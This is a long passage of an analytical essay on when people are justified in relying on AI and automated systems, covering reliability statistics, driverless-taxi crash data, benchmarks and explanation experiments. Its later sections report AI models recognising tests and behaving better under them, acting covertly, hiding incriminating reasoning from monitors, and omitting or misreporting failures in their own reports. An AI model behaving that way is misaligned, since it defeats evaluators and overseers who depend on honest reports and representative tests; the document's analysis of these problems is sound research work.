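Even an accurate success rate may be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. Suppose police use a face-matching program on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are on a wanted list. The program correctly classifies 95% of the people on the list and 95% of the others. It therefore flags 95 wanted people and 495 others, so an officer who stops the people it flags because it is "95% reliable" will stop the wrong person about 84% of the time.

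The officer can correct this mistake by asking how often flags are right, but the answer, 16%, describes flags in general, not the man she has stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, which covers situations closely linked to the one in question. A reliabilist can tell the officer to look for evidence about local reliability, such as whether the photograph is blurred or a second program agrees. With that evidence, her estimate fits the man's case better, but it still describes a group of similar cases. A doctor who relies on a blood test has the same problem, so it is not unique to opaque machines.

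Humphreys raised the related objection that a single error, if serious enough, can stop a machine from counting as reliable even if it hardly changes the success rate. Durán illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Its guidance software reused code that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal speed was too large for the number format the software used to store it.

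Durán replies that users should find out what caused the error before giving up on the machine. If the error does not recur when they run the program again under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck. If it does recur, the fault is probably systematic, and they should check whether the evidence of the machine's reliability was inadequate, mistaken or missing. The bad-luck explanation applies to few neural networks, because many of them give the same answer every time they receive the same input, so nearly all of their errors will recur.

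NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets were in her name. Nobody had considered such cases when judging whether the system was reliable. Durán suggests that a community of experts can examine the error and still endorse the system for other patients. That may be right, but the woman also needs somebody to check her own record.

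How much one error should count against a machine depends on what we learn from it. If testers expect one false match in 10,000 and find one, they have no reason to change their estimate. If the software fails in a way they had assumed was impossible, they need a new estimate, because the old one rested on a false assumption. The risk of a ruinous error is a reason not to use the machine for the task, but it doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

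### Neither instrument nor expert

Duede believes that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but denies that any familiar justification explains why. He does not think a good test record is enough. Networks that do equally well on test data can behave very differently in use, and because nobody can read the rules they have learned, scientists cannot easily tell which ones will fail.

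Duede then compares networks with scientific instruments. In a Geiger counter, radiation passing through a gas sets off a cascade of electrons, which the device detects. People can rely on such an instrument before they understand it. Seventeenth-century astronomers had no adequate theory of how lenses bend light, but Galileo kept improving his telescopes, and people used litmus to test for acids centuries before modern chemistry. In each case, a physical process that works the same way every time links the instrument to the thing it measures. A neural network is a mathematical function with no such link. Simulations also lack one, but scientists can justify the principles on which they built a simulation, whereas for a neural network they know only the arithmetic.

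Relying on an expert is justified differently. A physicist may reasonably accept a theorem without being able to follow its proof, because a respected mathematician has proved it and other mathematicians can evaluate the proof. Duede argues that even if a network has reasons for its output, nobody can evaluate them. Inkeri Koskinen objects that nobody can answer for an opaque AI the way a scientist answers for her results. This objection concerns accountability more than accuracy.

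Duede concludes that reliance on neural networks needs a new kind of justification, perhaps from experiments on the networks themselves. His own history of instruments suggests that this kind of justification may not be so new. Nobody understood why early telescopes worked, but observers learned when to rely on them by looking at a distant building and then walking over to check what they had seen.

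Networks do need more testing than most instruments. A thermometer that is right at 10 and 20 degrees will almost certainly be right at 15, but a network can classify two nearly identical photographs correctly and get a third wrong. Duede's argument is stronger against people who rely on a single test score than against computational reliabilists, who combine test results with other evidence, because he mostly considers each justification separately.

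### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already relies on treatments whose workings nobody fully understands. Doctors began prescribing aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists didn't discover the main way it relieves pain until 1971. Doctors have used lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing exactly why it helps. Doctors are justified in using these treatments because there is evidence that patients benefit. London therefore thinks medical AI should have to be proven accurate in a defined use, and that demanding explanations as well could deprive patients of more accurate tools.

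London also warns that plausible explanations can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The reasoning was easy to follow, but in a large trial two of the drugs increased deaths.

The argument seems to apply to any opaque detector, even a trained pigeon. The University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms* reports that people can quickly train pigeons to detect cancerous masses on X-rays. Alvarado, the philosopher it features, says this is no excuse for getting rid of radiologists. London can agree, because a good trial would justify relying on the pigeons for the task and the kind of scan tested, and a radiologist does much more than detect masses.

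The comparison with drugs has limits, because an aspirin tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, while an AI system may have to work with new scanners, patients and record-keeping habits. Regulators usually want trials that show what happens to patients who take a drug, whereas developers often test AI on old records. Durán discusses a network for predicting which pneumonia patients were at high risk. In the records, patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk, because doctors had treated them more intensively. A network could learn this pattern, score well on similar records and still be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home. London's argument therefore supports relying on AI that has done well in trials with patients, but gives much less support for relying on AI that has done well only on old records.

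### Models that people can read

Someone who could read the pneumonia model might have noticed the mistake about asthma before any patient came to harm. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that designers should use interpretable models, which people can understand from the start, for high-stakes decisions. As *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* explains, Rudin distrusts explanations added to an opaque model afterwards, because they show how the model might work rather than how it does. She also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate, although they take more time and expertise to build.

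One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. She points to a short rule that is about as accurate. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. A defendant can check whether the court has his age and record right and can argue that the rule is unfair, neither of which he can do when the formula is secret.

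When an interpretable model is as accurate as an opaque one, Rudin's case for using the interpretable model is strong. The choice is harder when the opaque model is more accurate, as AlphaFold is at predicting protein shapes. Suppose an opaque model is right 95% of the time in tests and an interpretable one 92%. The opaque model may have a hidden flaw that would reduce its accuracy in use to 80%, while experts have read the interpretable model and found no such flaw. If q is the probability of the flaw, the opaque model's expected accuracy is 95 − 15q per cent, which is below 92% when q is more than 20%. If the opaque model does well in a good trial, a hidden flaw is less likely and the case for using the model is stronger. Rudin's advice is most persuasive where trials are difficult or conditions change quickly.

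### Are machines held to a stricter standard?

Also in 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues objected that people demand more transparency from machines than from one another. A judge cannot describe the processes in her brain that led to a sentence, and she may have thought of the reasons she gives only afterwards. Courts accept those reasons without examining her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think that people should require reasons of the same practical kind for a machine's decisions, and that asking for a full account of its internal workings applies a double standard.

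The objection succeeds against the sceptical argument's first premise, because if justification required surveying every step, nobody could rely on a judge or a doctor either. It is less effective against people who want reasons they can check, since a lawyer can compare a judge's reasons with the law and the evidence, whatever happened in the judge's brain. People should apply the same standard to a machine if it produces reasons they can check in this way, but they have less to check if it produces only a score, as COMPAS does.

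We also have good reason to hold machines to a higher standard than people in some respects. People have long experience of how other people make mistakes, while a new kind of machine may fail in ways nobody expects. A bad judge affects the defendants in one courtroom, but thousands of courts can use the same flawed program. These differences justify testing machines more, but they don't justify preferring a less accurate person merely because she can explain herself.

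### When to defer to an AI

If an AI is reliable enough to count as an authority, a user still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two answers. The first, which he calls AI preemptionism, is that the AI's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. Its supporters argue that if the AI is more accurate than she is, mixing in her own judgment will only make her less accurate. The second, the total evidence view, is that she should add the AI's verdict, as a strong reason, to the reasons she already has.

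Lange favours the total evidence view, because an AI can overlook something a user knows and its opacity makes such gaps hard to see. On his account, a user should normally defer to an AI authority, but should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
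- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has a reason of her own that the AI probably did not consider.

A pharmacist who knew that some of the woman's prescriptions were for her pets would have had the fourth kind of reason to reject NarxCare's warning.

The two views often recommend the same answer with different degrees of confidence. Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of scans and an AI about 95%, the only possible answers are "cancer" and "no cancer", and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

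(0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) ≈ 89%.

The doctor should still accept the AI's answer. Preemptionism, which tells her to set her own opinion aside, would leave her 95% confident in that answer. Counting her opinion lowers her confidence to 89%, which raises the estimated chance of error from 5% to 11% and might justify another test. If a second AI, equally accurate and independent of the first, disagrees with it, the two answers cancel out and the doctor's own opinion should decide.

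Lange's fourth condition is the hardest to apply. A user has little indication of which factors an opaque AI's output already reflects, so she may overrule it because of one that is already included. People who prefer their own judgment, as many of Dietvorst's participants did, could find such a reason whenever they disagree. Lange hopes that looking for exceptions will maintain experts' skills, but recognising a good exception already takes skill, and the doctors who rely on AI most may have the least practice.

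A hospital could check whether its doctors use the fourth condition well by recording each time they overrule the AI, why, and whether the doctor or the AI was right. Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, because an authority must be accurate over a sustained period and let users detect when an exception applies. He thinks medical imaging systems with a narrow task and rigorous clinical validation are among the closest to qualifying.

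## How much does a record of success prove?

People often justify relying on a machine by saying it has never failed. Computational reliabilists count a history of success among their sources of evidence, but a clean record is much better evidence against frequent failures than against rare ones. How much it proves depends on how many cases it covers and how rare failures need to be.

### The rule of three

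Suppose an accountancy firm tries a program on 100 tax forms, and the program gets them all right. The firm cannot conclude that the program never makes mistakes, because a program that gets 1% of forms wrong would pass this test 37% of the time. A program that gets 10% wrong would pass only about once in 38,000 attempts, so the firm can rule out an error rate that high. Statisticians usually rule out any error rate that would give the program less than a 5% chance of a clean record.

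If the program fails at a rate f and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. The line therefore falls where

(1 − f)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so nf ≈ 3 and

f ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. It gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure.

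| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% (2.95% without the approximation) |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003%, or 3 in a million |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate rather than an estimate of it, so a program that has passed 100 trials may be perfect. The bound also does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 3%, because that chance depends partly on what the firm had reason to believe before the trials. If the firm began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, Bayes' rule happens to give almost the same figure. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

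A firm that insists on a clean record will also reject good programs. If it requires no mistakes in 100 forms, to be sure that a program gets fewer than 3% wrong, it will reject a program with a true error rate of 1% about 63% of the time. It can allow a few mistakes, but then it needs a longer test to reach the same bound.

### Driverless taxis

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation. They used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3/1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would probably take about 11 billion miles, because it takes many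 deaths to tell two similar rates apart. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them.

Developers have since collected many of these miles by carrying passengers. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total in March was just over 220 million, according to Quartz (2026), so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles every three months. Waymo compares its crashes with estimates of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

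| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Chance cannot explain the gap in injury crashes between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo's cars were in roughly 180, while by the company's benchmark, human drivers would have had more than 1,000 over the same distance. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the figures imply 3 for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. With 3 crashes observed, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is about 7.8, still 87% below the human figure.

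The record proves much less about deaths, which Waymo's comparison does not separate from serious injuries. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on Waymo's rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. But there has been at least one death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. Counting that death raises the bound to about 1.7. Waymo was not to blame, but the human rate also includes deaths in crashes that involved blameless drivers, so leaving this one out would make the comparison unfair.

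The fall in serious injuries is good indirect evidence that deaths have fallen too, since speeding and failing to give way cause both. This inference would be unreliable if the cars had a rare fault that killed people without first causing many less serious crashes.

### Which human drivers?

Much of the dispute over these figures is about the data on human drivers used for comparison. Crash counts are no use without mileage. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

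Waymo and human drivers also report crashes differently. Waymo must tell the US government about any contact that causes damage, while the government estimates that people fail to report 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which airbags deploy or people are seriously injured, though it thinks the human data probably omit more of those crashes than its own data do.

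The choice of streets matters more. Waymo's injury rate is slightly higher in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56), yet its advantage over people looks larger in San Francisco (90% compared with 71%) because the human rate there is more than three times as high. Waymo adjusts each city's human rate towards the areas where its cars drive most. This is reasonable because taxis spend more time on busy streets, but it makes the result depend on a statistical model. Even in Los Angeles, where its advantage is smallest, Waymo would need to have overstated the human injury rate almost threefold for the conclusion to be reversed.

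Independent researchers have also found an advantage for Waymo, though a smaller one. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception. Waymo's own comparison shows 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the result for a single city can depend on which crashes and which human drivers researchers include.

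The average driver is also a low standard for some purposes, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A city can use the average to judge whether driverless taxis reduce injuries overall, but a sober, careful woman choosing between a Waymo and her own car needs to compare Waymo's crash rate with her own. If she has half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate is still about 64% lower than hers. She would be safer driving herself only if her rate were less than a fifth of the average.

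For deaths, whether Waymo has driven far enough can depend on the baseline. Kalra and Paddock used the rate for 2013, which covered every kind of road. At the American rate for 2023, 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need only about 238 million miles without a death. But neither rate is quite right for Waymo, whose comparison leaves out freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz also point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

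### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers worry about failures that are much rarer than deaths on the road. Regulators expect an airliner's flight controls to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to show this, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system or 342 years for a thousand copies. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no known method of testing software avoids this problem.

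Engineers can reach such low rates for hardware by adding spare parts. If three components each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. This doesn't work for three copies of a program, because they all contain the same mistakes. Separate teams can write different versions, but these may still fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody. Butler and Finelli point out that showing that two versions fail independently, at the rates an airliner needs, would take as much testing as showing that a single system is reliable.

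Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayes' rule. Suppose an engineer has no prior view about how often a program fails, and it runs for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another T hours without failing is then about

t/(t + T).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the next billion.

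An engineer usually knows something about a program before testing it, and this helps. Suppose she thinks the program is equally likely to be flawless or to have a fault that causes a failure about once in 10,000 hours. If it runs for 30,000 hours without failing, the odds that it is flawless rise from even to about 20 to 1. But if the suspected fault would show up only once in 10 million hours, the same test leaves the odds almost unchanged. Her confidence that failures are that rare has to come from something else, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that these could justify a figure as precise as one in a billion.

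Regulators approved airliners that rely on software to control their flight before those airliners had built up their very good safety record. Given that record, the regulators may well have been right, but they could not have based their decision on it. Regulators also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

### Why a good record may not last

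Even a long record is useful only if the conditions behind the rule of three hold, in particular that future cases are like past ones. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis has driven 10 million miles without a serious injury, 1% of them in snow. The upper bound is 3 serious injuries per 10 million miles overall, but 3 per 100,000 miles in snow, which is 100 times as high. The company therefore can't rely on the overall figure if it wants to expand to a snowy city such as Minneapolis. Success can also make future cases different, because people tend to give harder work to a machine that has done well on easy work.

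The system must also stay the same. Waymo's 271 million miles cover several years, during which its engineers have changed the software many times. Adding all the miles together assumes that none of the changes made the cars more dangerous. If the company released new software every three months and counted only the 50 million miles driven with the latest version, the upper bound on deaths would be 6 per 100 million miles even if nobody had died, more than five times the human rate. Counting only the latest version is too strict when an update changes very little, but the engineers need some evidence that the change was small. Updates to AI models are often harder for outsiders to track. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, compares the model with older ones and notes that the older models' scores may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI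 tested at launch.

A record of success also depends on whether anyone notices the failures. If users notice only a share s of them, n cases without a known failure give an upper bound of 3/(sn) on the failure rate, instead of 3/n. For a chatbot that has answered 10,000 questions without a complaint, the bound is 0.3% if users notice one error in ten, compared with 0.03% if they notice every error. Unnoticed failures matter less for Waymo's injury record, because a crash that sets off an airbag is hard to overlook, but they matter a great deal for AI agents, which often report on their own work. The commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding, from its tests of two models released in November 2026, that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A user who relies on those reports will count some failures as successes.

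Finally, the trials must be independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 driving scenarios and runs each one 100 times with slightly different lighting. She has 10,000 results, but if the lighting makes no difference to the car, they contain no more information than 100. The upper bound is then 3%, not 0.03%.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Buyers of AI models usually have no record of how well a model does their own work, so they look at benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The model with the best score may owe part of it to luck. If a firm tests 20 programs on 100 forms each, and every program has a true error rate of 3%, there is about a 62% chance that at least one gets every form right. A firm that buys a program with a perfect score should still expect errors on 3% of forms.

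Luck affects a score less when a test has many questions, but those questions may still differ from the work the system will do. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch's staff gave both models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. None of the six models that Epoch tested fully met the standard on any task.

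An index can hide such a difference because it is an average. Suppose one model gets 90% of mathematics problems right and writes 60% of reports acceptably, while another scores 75% on both. They tie if the index weights the two kinds of task equally. But for an employer whose work is four-fifths report-writing and one-fifth mathematics, the first model succeeds on 66% of tasks and the second on 75%. Earlier versions of the same models showed a similar pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but puts Claude Fable 5.1 ahead on software engineering by 167 to 164.

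Those earlier versions also tied on Epoch's own tasks, at 65% each (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). So somebody who checked in October that the index matched results on real work would have been misled by it in November, after both companies had released new versions.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why AI models do better on benchmarks than in real work. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and some developers train their models for the benchmark. Real work also includes judgments that a benchmark may not test. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who did the same would have to redo the experiment, even if her code was well written.

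A model that scores 65% may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean it can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it. But they also removed a chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. A test that drops tasks once a machine can do them will understate how much of the job the machine can take over.

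Epoch's results cover one organisation's tasks, graded by people who know how they like things done. The ranking is different on other tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they thought it bad at software engineering. A law firm may learn more from their results than from Epoch's, but it would learn even more by grading both models on 50 pieces of its own past work.

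### When a machine can recognise a test

Some machines can detect when they are being tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The thousands of tests the cars had passed proved nothing about their emissions in normal driving, and researchers uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust from cars in traffic.

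AI models can come to recognise tests without anybody intending it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz argues that future versions will probably always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes its approach. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-6 Astra already sometimes recognised tests without mentioning it in its written reasoning. If so, counting the times a model mentions being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test.

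There is evidence that some models behave better when they recognise a test, though recognition need not change behaviour, just as a learner may drive as carefully the day after her driving test as she did during it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals that the model used to recognise tests. In some cases, it then misbehaved more often. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition accounted for only part of its improvement over them. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reports that a model acted covertly more often when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested. Both experiments used models from 2025, and neither shows how large the effect is in GPT-6.2 Astra.

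The effect on the inference is easy to calculate in the worst case. Suppose a model passes n tests, recognises a share r of them, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other (1 − r)n tests are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is

3/((1 − r)n).

If a model passes 10,000 tests without recognising any of them as tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.03%. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the bound rises to 0.3%, and if it recognises 99%, the bound is 3%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. A model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in tests would then have the same clean record, and more tests of the same kind would not help us tell them apart.

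Nobody knows r for a real model, which makes the problem worse than the formula suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra have similar scores on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and therefore takes the similar scores as a sign that the newer model's behaviour is getting worse. That goes too far, because the scores are equally compatible with the two models behaving alike, which is reason enough not to rely much on them. After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI amended the system card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

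Testers can try to make tests harder to tell from ordinary use. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios in its automated tests to make them more plausible and added a filter to remove unrealistic ones. Across ten models, both changes reduced how often the models recognised a test. A clean record is then more informative, but it still doesn't show how many tests the models recognised without saying so.

Testers can also use real work. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own employees' use of its coding agent, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence than an artificial puzzle, but the comparison depends on what share of each model's misbehaviour was flagged. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning,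 which is part of what OpenAI's monitors read. If the monitors caught 80% of the older model's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of the newer one's, half as many flags would mean that the two models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI could estimate those percentages by planting known examples of misbehaviour, as in Anthropic's permission study.

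## Do explanations help people rely on machines at the right times?

A test record can show how often a machine is right, but not whether its latest answer is right. Designers often add explanations to help users judge that, and an explanation can do three different things. Suppose a bookkeeper uses a program that classifies a restaurant bill as tax-deductible. The explanation might persuade her to accept the answer. It might show how the program produced the answer, for example that the word "client" on the bill was the deciding factor. Or it might let her check the answer by citing the tax rule and the line on the bill that satisfies it.

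An explanation can do one of these without the others. If the program reacted only to the word "client" but cites the right rule, the bookkeeper can check the answer but doesn't learn how the program reached it. If it truthfully reports that it reacted to "client", she knows how it works but still has to look up the rule. A fluent paragraph about business entertainment might only reassure her. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, warns about text like this, which looks like an explanation but serves to win approval.

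### Early experiments

When an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation can raise their scores merely by persuading them to accept its answers. Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, but in those examined by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI was more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people judging whether reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. They would have scored higher by accepting every answer the AI gave.

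Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Everyone who received AI advice also saw the AI's confidence in its answer, and some saw an explanation too. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's verdict, and for the logic questions, it was a short argument based on a test-preparation book.

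On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation got 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. They made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Explanations that used phrases chosen by a person instead of the AI worked no better.

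The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw highlighted words did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught participants to be wary.

### Making people think first

If people treat an explanation as a sign of competence without examining it, designers might do better to change when the advice appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea by showing 199 people photographs of meals and asking them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI recommended replacements, with figures for carbohydrate and flavour, and was right for about three meals in four.

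Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. It combines the three designs because their results did not differ reliably.

| | AI wrong | All meals |
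|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Designs that made people think first | 27% | 57% |

When people thought first, they followed 48% of the wrong advice, down from 64%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that their accuracy when the AI was right fell slightly, from roughly 72% to 67%. The designs would be worth using if following bad advice did more harm than rejecting good advice, or if the AI were wrong more often. Even with these designs, people did much worse in the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

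Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants rated the designs that made them think as more complex, and those who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. But average trust (3.72 out of 5, compared with 3.91) and willingness to use the system often (3.62 compared with 3.78) were not reliably lower for the designs that made people think. A company might still hesitate to adopt a design that adds 30 seconds to every decision, however its customers rate it.

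### Explanations and sources from chatbots

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

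The first two columns of the table show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two, calculated from these, show how many questions people would get right if they behaved the same way and Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time.

| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Score if Theta is 50% right | Score if Theta is 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
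| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

As in the earlier experiments, explanations led people to accept more of both the right and the wrong answers. Sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so only sources clearly helped people tell the two apart. But when a chatbot is usually right, persuading people to accept its answers can improve their accuracy more than helping them judge each answer. If Theta were right 90% of the time, people would be more accurate with explanations alone than with sources alone, and more accurate still if they accepted every answer. Persuasive explanations do the most harm when a normally accurate machine is given a kind of question it handles badly, because people then accept its wrong answers more readily.

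Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 28.2% of participants who saw an explanation said they would be likely to ask one, compared with 71.4% of those who saw only an answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right.

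Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% of questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so clicking probably accounts for only part of the difference. Clicking roughly doubled the time spent on a question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes, and everyone received $3.75 however well they did, so participants had little incentive to click.

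The sources in the experiment were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Chatbots have sometimes cited sources that do not support their claims or do not exist, and people who never open the sources may not notice. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots in real conversations, earlier experiments found that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support.

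### Displayed confidence

A machine can also display a confidence level, which takes less time to read than an explanation. This should help if the confidence level matches the machine's accuracy and if users have a better option when it is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people followed confident advice more often than hesitant advice, as they should, but their decisions did not improve. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them, so doubting its advice did not help them find the right answer.

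Suppose a program has low confidence in its answers for 20 of 100 expenses and is right about 11 of those. A bookkeeper who would get 15 of the 20 right gains four correct answers by using her own judgment on them, while a trainee who would get 10 right loses one. Either could instead use the program's warning to send difficult cases to a specialist, an option most experiments do not offer.

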